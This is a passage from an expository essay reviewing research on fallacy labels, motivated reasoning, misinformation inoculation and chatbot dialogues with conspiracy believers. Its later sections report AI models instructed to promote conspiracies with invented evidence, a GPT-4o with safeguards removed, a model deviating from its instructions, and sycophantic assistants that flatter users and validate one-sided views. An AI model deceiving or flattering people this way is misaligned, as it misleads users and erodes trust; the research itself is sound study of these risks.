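*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) argued that games such as *Bad News* mostly produce this kind of suspicion. It reanalysed five earlier studies using signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true from false (discrimination) from a general tendency to answer "true" or "false". Discrimination improved by 0.17 among players and by 0.09 in control groups, who played Tetris or did nothing. That difference could easily be due to chance. Players mainly became more likely to rate all news as false.

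Including true items in the test doesn't fully solve the problem. Roozenbeek and colleagues scored discrimination as the gap between a person's average ratings of neutral and manipulative posts. Higham and co-authors object that this gap can grow even when people get no better at telling the two apart. For example, a very trusting reader might believe 95 of 100 true headlines and 60 of 100 false ones. If she became stricter without getting better at telling them apart, she might believe 81 and 30, assuming that her impressions follow bell curves. The gap would grow from 35 to 51. She would also make fewer mistakes overall, so some extra suspicion can help a gullible reader.

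*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) is the main reply. It applied signal detection theory to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious in general. Two of its five authors, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, had worked on the YouTube videos. In his newsletter piece *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford calls the result a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis, which covered far fewer experiments.

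Separate tests of *Bad News* have been less favourable. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports four replications by different teams, in which the game reduced belief in true tweets as much, or nearly as much, as in false ones. An earlier study in India was an exception, with players getting better at telling true from false even by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's method. But *Re-examining the bad news game*, a recent retest in India with a similar design, found no significant overall change in either discrimination or suspicion.

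The case for the videos is stronger. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed only games, and Simchon and colleagues answer the objection about rating gaps with a pooled result that uses the method the critics recommend. The videos' benefit outside an experiment is less certain. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* describes the evidence from real settings as surprisingly limited and itself reports limited effectiveness. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, one kind of inoculation made people slightly better at identifying false statements that favoured delaying climate action (an effect of about 0.11), but did not improve their judgments of true statements or of false ones that favoured acting.

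### The person whose argument gets the label

None of these experiments shows how the label affects the resident. Researchers have sometimes avoided people like her on purpose. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, which builds on Schmid and Betsch's work, did not recruit science deniers, because they are less willing than other people to change their minds. Younis's participants, like those in earlier straw man studies, were onlookers, and Younis calls for tests on the targets themselves.

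For now, the case against labelling someone's argument to their face rests largely on experience. An internet forum post argues that most people hear "that's a fallacy" as an attack and deny or ignore it, and that if they accept it, they conclude only that they need a better argument for the same view. The post also argues that a label often fails to identify the assumption that led to the bad argument.

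The post's example is a Scotsman who says that no Scot would commit a certain crime. When he hears that one has, he replies that no *true* Scot would. Logicians call this the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, but telling him so doesn't address his assumption that one criminal would disgrace the whole country. The post suggests questioning that assumption instead. If he agrees that an admirable country can contain some bad people, he no longer needs the fallacy.

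The post offers no data, but it is consistent with some of the research that Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri review. People consider fallacies acceptable in a quarrel, but not in a discussion meant to convince the other person. A resident who thinks she is in a fight may therefore agree that her question was a false choice and see nothing wrong with it. People who look for counterarguments also tend to ask whether a premise is true rather than whether it supports the conclusion. Many fallacy labels concern the second question, so they may seem irrelevant to someone who is sure of her facts.

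She may also be right to keep her conclusion. A bad argument for closing the plant is not evidence for keeping it open, and her own reasons, the plant's age and cost, do not depend on the question about Chernobyl. Neighbours who were swayed by that question have more reason to reconsider.

An experiment on people in the resident's position would therefore need to target something that supports the belief, such as the unstated premise about forty-year-old plants. It could give some people only the name of the fallacy, others only the explanation, and others both. The neighbour's reply at the meeting included both, and the resident could accept the suggestion to repair the plant without admitting that she had posed a false choice.

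## Whether skilled reasoners only defend their side better

A resident who has just learned the term "false choice" could apply it to her own question about Chernobyl, or only to what her neighbour says. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, warned in a 2007 blog post, *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, that many people apply such ideas only to others. He once told his mother that when experts say they are 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time. He added that she should be just as sceptical of herself, and she replied that this was great and she would use it all the time. An acquaintance who learned about overconfidence stopped trusting experts but trusted his own elaborate forecast. When Yudkowsky told him that clever people can argue themselves into mistakes, he began accusing Yudkowsky of being a clever arguer, without pointing to a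 flaw in what Yudkowsky had said.

In outline form, the argument behind these stories looks like this:

- Conclusion: Teaching people to analyse arguments, without changing what they want to believe, hardens their beliefs.
  - People scrutinise arguments against their beliefs more than arguments for them.
  - Skill makes that scrutiny more effective.
  - (Unstated) People who learn to analyse arguments use the skill mainly on arguments they dislike.

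The argument fails if any one of these premises is false. Yudkowsky's conclusion is milder. He still teaches people about biases, but only after explaining at length how people use such knowledge against their opponents. Apart from the anecdotes, his evidence is a pair of experiments by two political scientists.

### Harder on the other side's arguments

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Taber and Lodge asked 262 students at Stony Brook University to rate four arguments for and four against gun control or affirmative action, all taken from real campaigners such as the National Rifle Association. They told the students to set their feelings aside and warned them that they would have to explain the controversy to other students. Students with strong opinions still tended to rate their own side's arguments as stronger, as did those who knew the most about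 politics. The least knowledgeable third showed little or no bias.

A computer secretly timed how long students read each argument. Those with strong opinions or a lot of political knowledge spent 4 to 7 seconds (25% to 50%) longer on opposing arguments than on those for their own side. In the second experiment, students also wrote down their thoughts. They wrote more thoughts about opposing arguments, and almost all of these were critical. When students could choose eight of sixteen hidden arguments knowing only their sources, the most knowledgeable third took 70% to 75% from their own side.

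Opposing arguments might take longer to read simply because they are less familiar. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues avoided this problem by having people unknowingly judge their own arguments. In the first of two experiments, 237 Americans solved five logic problems and wrote a reason for each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument attributed to someone else. For one problem, the answer and argument were actually the participant's own, and the researchers told the participant that they had originally given a different answer.

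About half of the participants noticed the trick. Among those who did not, 56% rejected their own argument. The rejection rate was 66% for arguments supporting wrong answers and 41% for arguments supporting right ones. A second experiment produced nearly the same figures.

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover article about the study, points out that people who missed the trick may not have been paying attention. People who picked between the two answers at random would have rejected their own argument half the time, so the 56% means little by itself. But random picking would not make them reject bad arguments so much more often than good ones.

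The second experiment also shows how little people check an argument while writing it. Participants gave a quick answer, then wrote a reason for it and could change their minds. Of 164 people, 141 kept their first answer, and they kept wrong answers about as often as right ones.

Both studies support the premise that people scrutinize arguments unequally. But when Trouche and colleagues' participants scrutinized arguments more closely, they found fault with bad ones more readily than good ones. The ammunition argument holds only if closer scrutiny leads people to fault good arguments as readily as bad ones. People have little reason to do that with logic problems, but they might with gun control.

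### Whether skill makes people more one-sided

In *Learning to reason*, Perkins (2019) reports twelve older experiments in which students wrote their thoughts on public issues, such as whether a nuclear freeze would make world war less likely. Among 99 college and graduate students, those who scored higher on a short IQ test gave more arguments for their own side (a correlation of 0.37) but no more for the other side (−0.08). The same pattern appeared among 20 high school students but not in another high school sample of 36, and Perkins could not explain the difference.

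A course can't easily teach intelligence, so Perkins's comparison of courses is more directly relevant to the argument. The table shows how many more arguments students gave at the end of each course than at the start.

| Course | Students | Own side | Other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school debate, two semesters | 33 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Liberal arts college stressing critical thinking, two semesters | 35 | +0.6 | +0.4 (could be chance) |
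| Graduate course in educational design, one semester | 27 | 0.0 | +0.5 (could be chance) |
| First year of law school, two semesters | 41 | +0.1 (could be chance) | +0.3 (could be chance) |
| Reasoning course designed by the researchers, four weeks | 37 | +0.4 (could be chance) | +1.1 |

The debate students are the best example in these experiments of people using reasoning skills only to defend their own side. Their teachers stressed both sides of every issue, and debaters sometimes had to argue both in one weekend, yet the students learned only to give more reasons for what they already thought. The four-week course had the opposite result. Its exercises made students produce reasons against their own position, and the number they gave rose from 1.2 to 2.3. None of the courses had an untrained comparison group, and the researchers' course taught much the same thing they tested. Still,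 the contrast counts against the unstated premise, because how students used their skill seems to have depended on what they had practised.

In another of Perkins's experiments, an interviewer pressed 20 high school students to develop their case on both sides. The students began with an average of 0.7 arguments for the other side. With prompting, they added an average of 4.9 more, almost balancing the two sides. Three students reversed their position. Of those who kept it, four became more confident and one became less confident. Students with higher IQ scores were less likely to shift, and those who did shift tended to become surer of their position. With so few students, this is only a hint that able people can consider both sides and become more convinced.

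The best-known evidence that skill makes bias worse involves numbers. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024) gives an example of the kind of problem these experiments use:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 of 298) and in 84% of the others (107 of 128), so the figures favour gun control. A hasty reader compares only 223 with 107 and concludes that gun control increases crime.

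Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 Americans a problem like this, about either a ban on carrying concealed handguns or a cream for skin rashes. The researchers switched the column headings at random, so that the right answer on the handgun ban sometimes suited liberals and sometimes conservatives. Highly numerate people did much better than less numerate people on the skin cream problem, but on the handgun problem they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. People whose side the data favoured were more likely to answer the handgun problem correctly than people whose side the data went against, by 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 points among the highly numerate.

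Kahan and colleagues propose that numerate people accept the hasty answer when they like it and do the arithmetic when they don't. If so, skill did not help people read unwelcome data, but it did not make them worse at it either.

This finding has not replicated well. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent study that replicated it, six that failed to and three with mixed results. One of the six failures, *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019), tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration and found no extra polarisation among highly numerate people. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022) reports that, among 1,114 participants, Democrats and Republicans read tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns equally well.

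The original researchers had blamed such failures on small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested five topics, including gun control, on a representative panel of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. People were 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved their accuracy equally whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the bias was, if anything, larger among less numerate people.

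Opinion surveys can still show wider political divisions among skilled reasoners than among other people. According to PsyPost's *study finds coronavirus related polarization is stronger*, a 2020 survey of 1,267 Americans about COVID-19 found this pattern. But people who score well on reasoning tests may also follow politics more closely and know better what their party thinks, which would divide them even if they never misused their reasoning. There is fairly good evidence that skill helps people build their own case, but the evidence that it makes them misread the other side's case is now weak.

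### What balanced evidence does to opinions

If people keep more of the arguments they like than of those they dislike, even a balanced set could harden their opinions. The classic evidence is the 1979 study of opinions on the death penalty by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Taber and Lodge object that it asked people whether their views had become more extreme instead of measuring those views before and after. They add that many later studies that took both measurements found no polarisation.

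Their own experiments did find polarisation. Among the most knowledgeable third of students who rated arguments about affirmative action, someone who began 10 points from the average ended up about 12.7 points from it. Students with the most biased ratings polarised, while those with the least biased ratings did not, which suggests that the bias caused the polarisation. But the least knowledgeable third moved almost as far on affirmative action, to about 12 points, although their ratings showed no reliable bias.

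*Measuring processing biases in balanced argument experiments* (Banisch and Shamon, 2023) describes a larger experiment in which 1,078 people each read seven arguments for and seven against one of six ways of producing energy. The researchers measured attitudes before and after, and used a mathematical model to estimate how strongly people had favoured arguments they already agreed with. The estimated bias was weak enough for attitudes to become more moderate on gas and biomass, but strong enough to polarise them on coal, solar power, and onshore and offshore wind.

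In the model, a small increase in bias can move people from moderation to polarisation. To see how this could happen, suppose that a person's attitude reflects the balance of reasons she remembers, and that a supporter of solar power remembers three reasons for it for every one against. If she accepts two new friendly arguments for each hostile one, her view becomes more moderate despite her bias, because two to one is more balanced than three to one. If she accepts five for each hostile one, her view becomes more extreme. Biased reading therefore establishes the conclusion of the ammunition argument only if the bias is stronger than the imbalance in the reasons a person already remembers.

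Bardolph and Coulson (2018), in *The Role of Affective Involvement and Knowledge in Processing Mixed Evidence*, call polarisation "relatively rare". They had 141 students in San Diego read three arguments for and three against either animal testing or the death penalty. Students rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger, but this bias had no detectable link to how much they knew about the topic or about politics, contrary to what Taber and Lodge found. Changes in the students' opinions were related both to their biases and to the quality of the arguments, as judged by people in earlier experiments.

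Students also gave their opinion twice on the other topic, which they read nothing about, and their answers drifted towards the middle. Bardolph and Coulson corrected for this drift. Without that correction, drift can look like moderation, so polarisation may be somewhat more common than the failed attempts to find it imply. Results on four of Banisch and Shamon's six topics also suggest this. Polarisation after balanced evidence does happen, but it depends heavily on the topic, and none of these experiments shows that learning to analyse arguments makes it more likely.

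### Moving apart without bias

Two people can read the same evidence and move further apart without either reasoning badly. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 40% chance that a nuclear plant is safe, and her neighbour thinks there is a 60% chance. The company that owns the plant publishes a report saying it is safe, and a campaign group publishes one saying it is not.

The neighbour believes that the company's engineers are careful, so its report is four times as likely if the plant is safe as if it isn't. He thinks the campaigners would call any plant dangerous, which gives their report a likelihood ratio of 1. The resident trusts the campaigners and ignores the company in the same way. Bayes' rule gives these odds that the plant is safe:

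Neighbour: 3/2 × 4 × 1 = 6, or 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

Resident: 2/3 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/6, or 1 to 6, a probability of 14%.

They were 20 percentage points apart and are now 72 points apart, and both have calculated correctly. At least one of them is wrong about which sources to trust, but may have reached that mistake reasonably. Druckman and McGrath (2018) suggest that a similar disagreement over which information is credible may partly explain why American Democrats and Republicans disagree about climate change. The two parties may not simply be rejecting whatever they don't want to hear.

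Taber and Lodge have some sympathy for this reading of their results, but they add that someone who distorts all evidence to fit her view can't learn from it.

Researchers could distinguish ammunition from honest updating by asking people, before showing them a source, how much weight they would give it. Suppose the neighbour says in advance that he would give an inspector's report a likelihood ratio of 3, whichever way it came out. If the inspector then finds the plant unsafe, the neighbour's confidence should fall from 60% to 33%. If it stays at 60% because he notices flaws that he would have overlooked in a favourable report, he has changed his standard to suit the result. If the ammunition argument is right, this should happen more among people randomly assigned to learn about premises and fallacies. If those people kept to their stated weights at least as well as everyone else, the argument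 would be wrong, even if their opinions ended up far apart.

None of the studies above did this. Stagnaro and colleagues came closest to ruling out honest updating, because they asked only what the numbers in a table showed, which does not depend on trusting whoever collected them. When they allowed for people's prior beliefs about the topic, the advantage for welcome answers fell only from 9 to 8 percentage points. Some of the one-sidedness therefore looks like real bias, but it did not grow with skill, and the participants had no training. The business students in Paris who played the detective game did have training, and they gave fewer arguments for their first idea, but the topic was an imaginary motor race, which few of them can have cared much about.

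### Arguing with other people

The cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber propose in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that one-sided reasoning, treated so far as a fault, is how reasoning normally works. According to their argumentative theory, the function of reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade other people and to evaluate the arguments they offer. Someone who wants to persuade has little use for reasons against her own view, and she can start with a weak argument because her listeners will tell her what is wrong with it. Listeners need to be stricter to avoid being misled. Trouche and colleagues, who include Mercier, interpret their results in this way.

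On this view, a skilled but one-sided reasoner does little harm as long as she has to argue with someone who disagrees. Each person argues for one side and checks the other's arguments. *Natural born arguers*, an article that applies the theory to education, illustrates this with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, and only about 15% work out on their own that it costs 5. But when someone shows the others the argument for 5 cents, many see at once that it is right.

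The article recommends that teachers spend less effort trying to transform how students reason alone and more on setting up good group discussions. Like Yudkowsky, it warns that lessons about bias can backfire, because people easily spot other people's biases and miss their own. It also describes any improvement from such lessons as short-lived. That now looks too pessimistic, since players of the Pittsburgh game were still less biased eight to twelve weeks later.

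Discussion can correct people only if they can recognise a good argument from someone they distrust. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that distrust makes people put less effort into understanding an argument but does not change their verdict once they have understood it. In an experiment they cite, people seemed to rate equally strong arguments the same whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted. The prediction is plausible for the bat and ball, where listeners can check every step themselves, but less so for the two reports on the nuclear plant, which rely on measurements readers can't repeat.

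In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, Evans (2011) accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but maintains it has since gained other uses. If he is right, people can also learn to reason better when alone, and Perkins's four-week course offers some support for that.

Who people reason with also matters, because discussion can make a group more extreme. Bardolph and Coulson note that this is especially true of a group with a strong shared identity. The resident would therefore get little correction from her fellow campaigners, or from an AI model that supplied arguments only for her side. She would need the neighbour who called her question a false choice to challenge her, and he would need her to check his trust in the company's engineers.

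## Conspiracy believers in dialogue with a chatbot, with and without evidence

The neighbour can challenge the resident because he knows something about the nuclear plant. Someone who believes the moon landings were faked is harder to challenge, because committed believers have often collected more material than the people who argue with them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had an AI model challenge conspiracy believers.

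### An answer to each believer's reasons

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that led them to it. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, condensed the theory into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). People who gave it at least 50 counted as believers. The model then received each believer's reasons and rating, and instructions to persuade them the theory was wrong. For instance, someone who thought the flag on the moon had waved in the wind might read that a rod along the top edge held it out. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. A randomly chosen control group talked with the same model about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs.

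In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more after the conversation about the theory than after the unrelated one. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Believers who discussed the theory lost about a fifth of their initial confidence, while the control groups lost 1% to 3%. When the researchers recontacted people from the first experiment two months later, the effect had not detectably shrunk. The effect was weaker, at about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

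These figures come from the original analysis, which contained errors. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, since published in *Science*, reports that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error put stray rows in the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand corrected the dataset behind the paper, *Data from* (2024), in September 2026. They now count 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and still report a fall of about 20% that lasted two months. The main finding looks safe, as the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students also reproduced it in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

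### What the model could do without

The same three researchers then examined the parts of their method in *Just the Facts*. In the first of two experiments, they randomly assigned 1,290 believers to eight versions of the procedure.

| Version | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| The model informs people and does not try to persuade them | 11.6 |
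| The model's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| People know that the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| People expect a debate | 11.9 |
| The statement that people rate leaves out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| People rate the theory before they set out their evidence | 10.3 |
| The model may not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. The model still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. An earlier version of *Just the Facts* reported that this had no effect. The current version reports a small fall in belief that is unlikely to be due to chance, though part of it may be drift, since belief also fell 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated topic in the second experiment. The experiment could reliably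 detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so some of the other changes may have weakened the effect by a third undetected.

The version in which people rated the theory early tests whether describing the evidence for a belief is enough to weaken it. People who rated the theory before describing their evidence in detail averaged 82.5, and those who did so afterwards averaged 80.5. That gap could easily be chance, and everyone had already said briefly why they believed the theory before rating it. Still, describing the evidence seems to have done little or nothing to weaken belief until the model answered it.

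In the second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation and by 11.8 points after a single message that addressed the person's reasons. After adjusting for drift, the message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, though the true share could be anywhere from 58% to 100%.

The ban on evidence stopped the restricted model from both offering new facts and pointing out flaws in the believer's logic, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered. The researchers had other AI models sort the claims made in the conversations. In the first experiment, 47% were specific facts and only 4% were logical inferences, which suggests that facts accounted for most of the effect. But none of the eight versions of the model exposed the gaps in someone's argument without supplying new information.

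### A chatbot that only asks

Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, tested something close to that. Street epistemology is a style of conversation that explores how a person came to believe something and whether their way of reaching that belief was reliable, without arguing against it. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to play "Chip", a friendly character who asked people, one question at a time, how they had arrived at their belief, what reservations they had, and how they would view evidence against it. Chip was not supposed to state any facts or opinions.

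Americans first rated their agreement with seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10. For each person, the researchers picked a theory rated at least 6, and as close to 8 as possible. They then randomly assigned people to chat with Chip, write down their reservations about the theory, or write down their reasons for believing it. A separate group wrote down reservations about an ordinary belief, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

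Agreement fell in all four groups, and no two groups differed significantly. This seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, because people became less convinced even though Chip offered no evidence. But the drop could be regression to the mean, which the study can't rule out because no group simply gave its rating twice. Suppose someone's agreement with a theory wavers between 6 and 8. If she happens to say 8 and the researchers pick that theory, her next answer will probably be lower whatever she does in between.

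Several of the other results fit this explanation. Writing down reasons *for* a theory lowered agreement about as much as chatting with Chip did. That is odd if reflection caused the change, although some people may have noticed how thin their reasons were, as Fisher and Keil's participants did. Beliefs about food fell about as much as beliefs in conspiracies. The third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies behind events showed no significant fall. Meyer and colleagues suggest that these people's beliefs express a stable worldview. That is plausible, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. An 8 from someone who usually doubts such theories is more likely to be a fluke than an 8 from someone who readily suspects conspiracies, which probably reflects a settled opinion.

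Chip may have had some effect of its own. In the experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, people who chatted about something else lost only 1% to 3% of their confidence, so drift can be small. However, those researchers did not pick theories by how close they were to a particular score. Any effect was modest, because the regression tables imply that scores fell by an average of less than one point on Chip's 11-point scale. Questions worked better in *Beyond argumentation*, which did have a control group.

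In one sample chat, a participant who believed that Jeffrey Epstein was murdered to protect his criminal network told Chip that undeniable proof would change their mind. Chip, which is limited to asking questions, had no evidence to offer and asked about the participant's assumptions instead. Meyer and colleagues see this limit as an advantage because it keeps the chatbot from stating falsehoods. To compare Chip's questions with factual replies properly, researchers would need to randomly assign believers to one of the two or to a chat about pets.

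### Experts, labels and fact sheets

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment in which some of the 955 participants believed they were talking to an AI and others to a human expert. Confidence in their conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs fell by similar amounts either way, which is evidence against the idea that people deferred to the factual chatbot because they think machines are neutral. Both descriptions suggest competence, though, so the result might not hold if participants thought they were talking to a stranger or a political opponent.

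Trust in AI still made some difference. Pooling three experiments, *Just the Facts* reports a larger effect among people who trusted AI more, but an effect of 10.7 points even among people whose trust was well below average. This partly supports Dutilh Novaes's view that trust comes before argument. The studies probably did not include people who distrusted AI so much that they would never open a chatbot.

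Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied more deeply rooted beliefs in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Their 1,224 American participants endorsed at least one antisemitic theory, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. A conversation with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief by 13.1 points more than a chat about working from home, and by 9.3 points more than reading only a notice that called the belief a dangerous conspiracy theory.

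The difference between those two figures implies that the notice lowered belief by about 4 points. This result helps answer a question left open by the experiments on naming fallacies, which is how believers respond when the label is applied to them. On average, the label did not backfire, but it lowered belief much less than answering the person's reasons did. However, the notice labeled the belief as a whole, and people may react differently when someone names a fallacy in their argument.

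About half of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Much of this reduction came from a fall in the control group's belief, and the treated group kept about 80% of its initial drop in belief. The effect was weaker among the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories in general. Attitudes towards Jews did not change detectably overall, but among the 266 people who began with an unfavourable view, they improved by about 7 points out of 100 relative to the control group.

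Old conspiracy theories are easier for a model to answer because people have been debunking them for decades. To test newer ones, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 (472 participants) and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants). Conversations with the model lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points respectively, compared with an unrelated chat. These effects were a little over half the size of the effect on older theories.

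Some participants instead read a fixed list of what was known about the shooting. The conversation's effect was larger than the list's by 5.6 and 6.5 points, so the list had an effect of only about 1 point. Facts seem to do little to change believers' minds unless they address the believers' own reasons. Exposing a belief's structure is therefore useful even if it changes nothing by itself, because it shows which facts are relevant. A standard leaflet would miss many of these facts, because 60% of the claims supporting the "Great Replacement", the theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians, were each made by only one believer in the study.

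Little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model had few facts to use. It relied less on evidence and logic than in conversations about older theories, and more on open questions and on the point that unanswered questions do not prove a plot. Belief still fell, which suggests that careful reasoning about missing evidence can help reduce it. It is less clear whether people applied the lesson to later events. Two months after the Trump conversations, the odds of thinking that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden from most people were about half as high among treated participants as among the others. But the Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church a few weeks later.

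### The same method in reverse

In all these experiments, the researchers chose which side the model argued, and they chose the more accurate one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. In all but one experiment, the instructions allowed the model to lie. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false, so raising someone's belief in one usually made that person less accurate.

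| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When allowed to lie, the models raised belief about as easily as they lowered it. GPT-5.2 was the exception. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by an average of 14 points.

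Someone who judged these chatbots by how far they moved people would rate a liar as highly as an honest debunker. Asking users would not reliably help either. In the first experiment, people gave the model that promoted the theory higher marks for the strength and novelty of its arguments, and they thought it no more biased than the debunker. (Across all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the models followed instructions, the debunkers got the better ratings overall.)

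The instruction to be accurate cut the promoting effect by roughly two-thirds and left the debunking effect about the same. This was partly because GPT-4o did not promote the theory in 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. It often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the unrestricted model's effect, although only about 6% of its claims were false.

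A chatbot could mislead someone by selecting which true facts to present. It could tell someone who lives near a nuclear plant about every fault the plant has reported in forty years and never mention that other plants report just as many. Each premise would pass a fact-check, and an argument map would not show the missing comparison unless somebody knew enough to add it as an objection.

Debunking produced more very large changes in belief than promotion did. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the last experiment, participants wrote social media posts before and after the conversation. After debunking, the proportion who would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, while none of the models promoting the theory raised it by more than 9.

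Corrections could also undo false beliefs. After the first experiment, a second conversation corrected the false claims that the promoting model had made, and belief ended 5.8 points lower than it had started. In a later experiment, one participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction. The researchers selected this case, but it shows how closely a rating can follow the latest argument. Outside an experiment, there may be nobody to correct the false claims, and a model can agree with its user without being told to.

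When someone believes a false claim less, that does not show they have become better at judging claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in misinformation but did not give them a lasting ability to tell true from false on their own.

As with news headlines, a better test would include true theories as well as false ones. The 2024 experiments included a few true ones by accident, because 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra programme. Talking to the model did not lower their belief on average, but with so few people the estimate ranges from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The nearest equivalent for reflection without new facts is the group that thought about food. They lost about as much confidence in their everyday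 beliefs as others lost in conspiracy theories, so reflection may have made people less sure of whatever they were thinking about.

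## Assistants that agree with the user

The models in the conspiracy experiments argued with people because researchers had told them to. An ordinary assistant is more likely to agree with its user or flatter them, a tendency called sycophancy. Developers may encourage this unintentionally, because they train models partly to satisfy users, and people like to hear that they are right. If the resident asks an assistant about the nuclear plant and mentions that she wants it closed, it may give her several new reasons for closing it and hardly any against. She may then use those reasons to argue for closure at the next meeting.

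*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The forum had blamed the poster in every case, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

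### Two kinds of chatbot on gun control

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how a chatbot's agreement affects people's political opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes their three experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of their view, before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to validate the person's view in one group and to challenge it in another, and gave the model no instructions in a third. A control group chatted about dogs and cats.

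*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and 4.0 points more certain. The challenging one made them 2.3 points less extreme than in the control group. These shifts are small compared with the falls of 10 points or more in the conspiracy experiments. The researchers had expected the model without instructions to make attitudes more extreme too, but it had no significant effect.

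People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the challenging ones highly biased. Both kinds were instructed to take a side, so users' sense of bias seems to be a poor guide to whether an assistant is giving them evidence for only one side. The agreeable chatbots also raised people's opinions of their own intelligence and empathy.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three newer models, tested the effects of agreement and information separately. Some chatbots supplied facts, and others only validated or disagreed. Among people who received facts, those with an agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than those with a challenging one. Without facts, there was no such difference. Validation made the chats more enjoyable, but the one-sided facts changed the attitudes. A developer who removed only the validation would therefore leave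 in place the more important problem, the one-sided facts.

### Who was right in a quarrel

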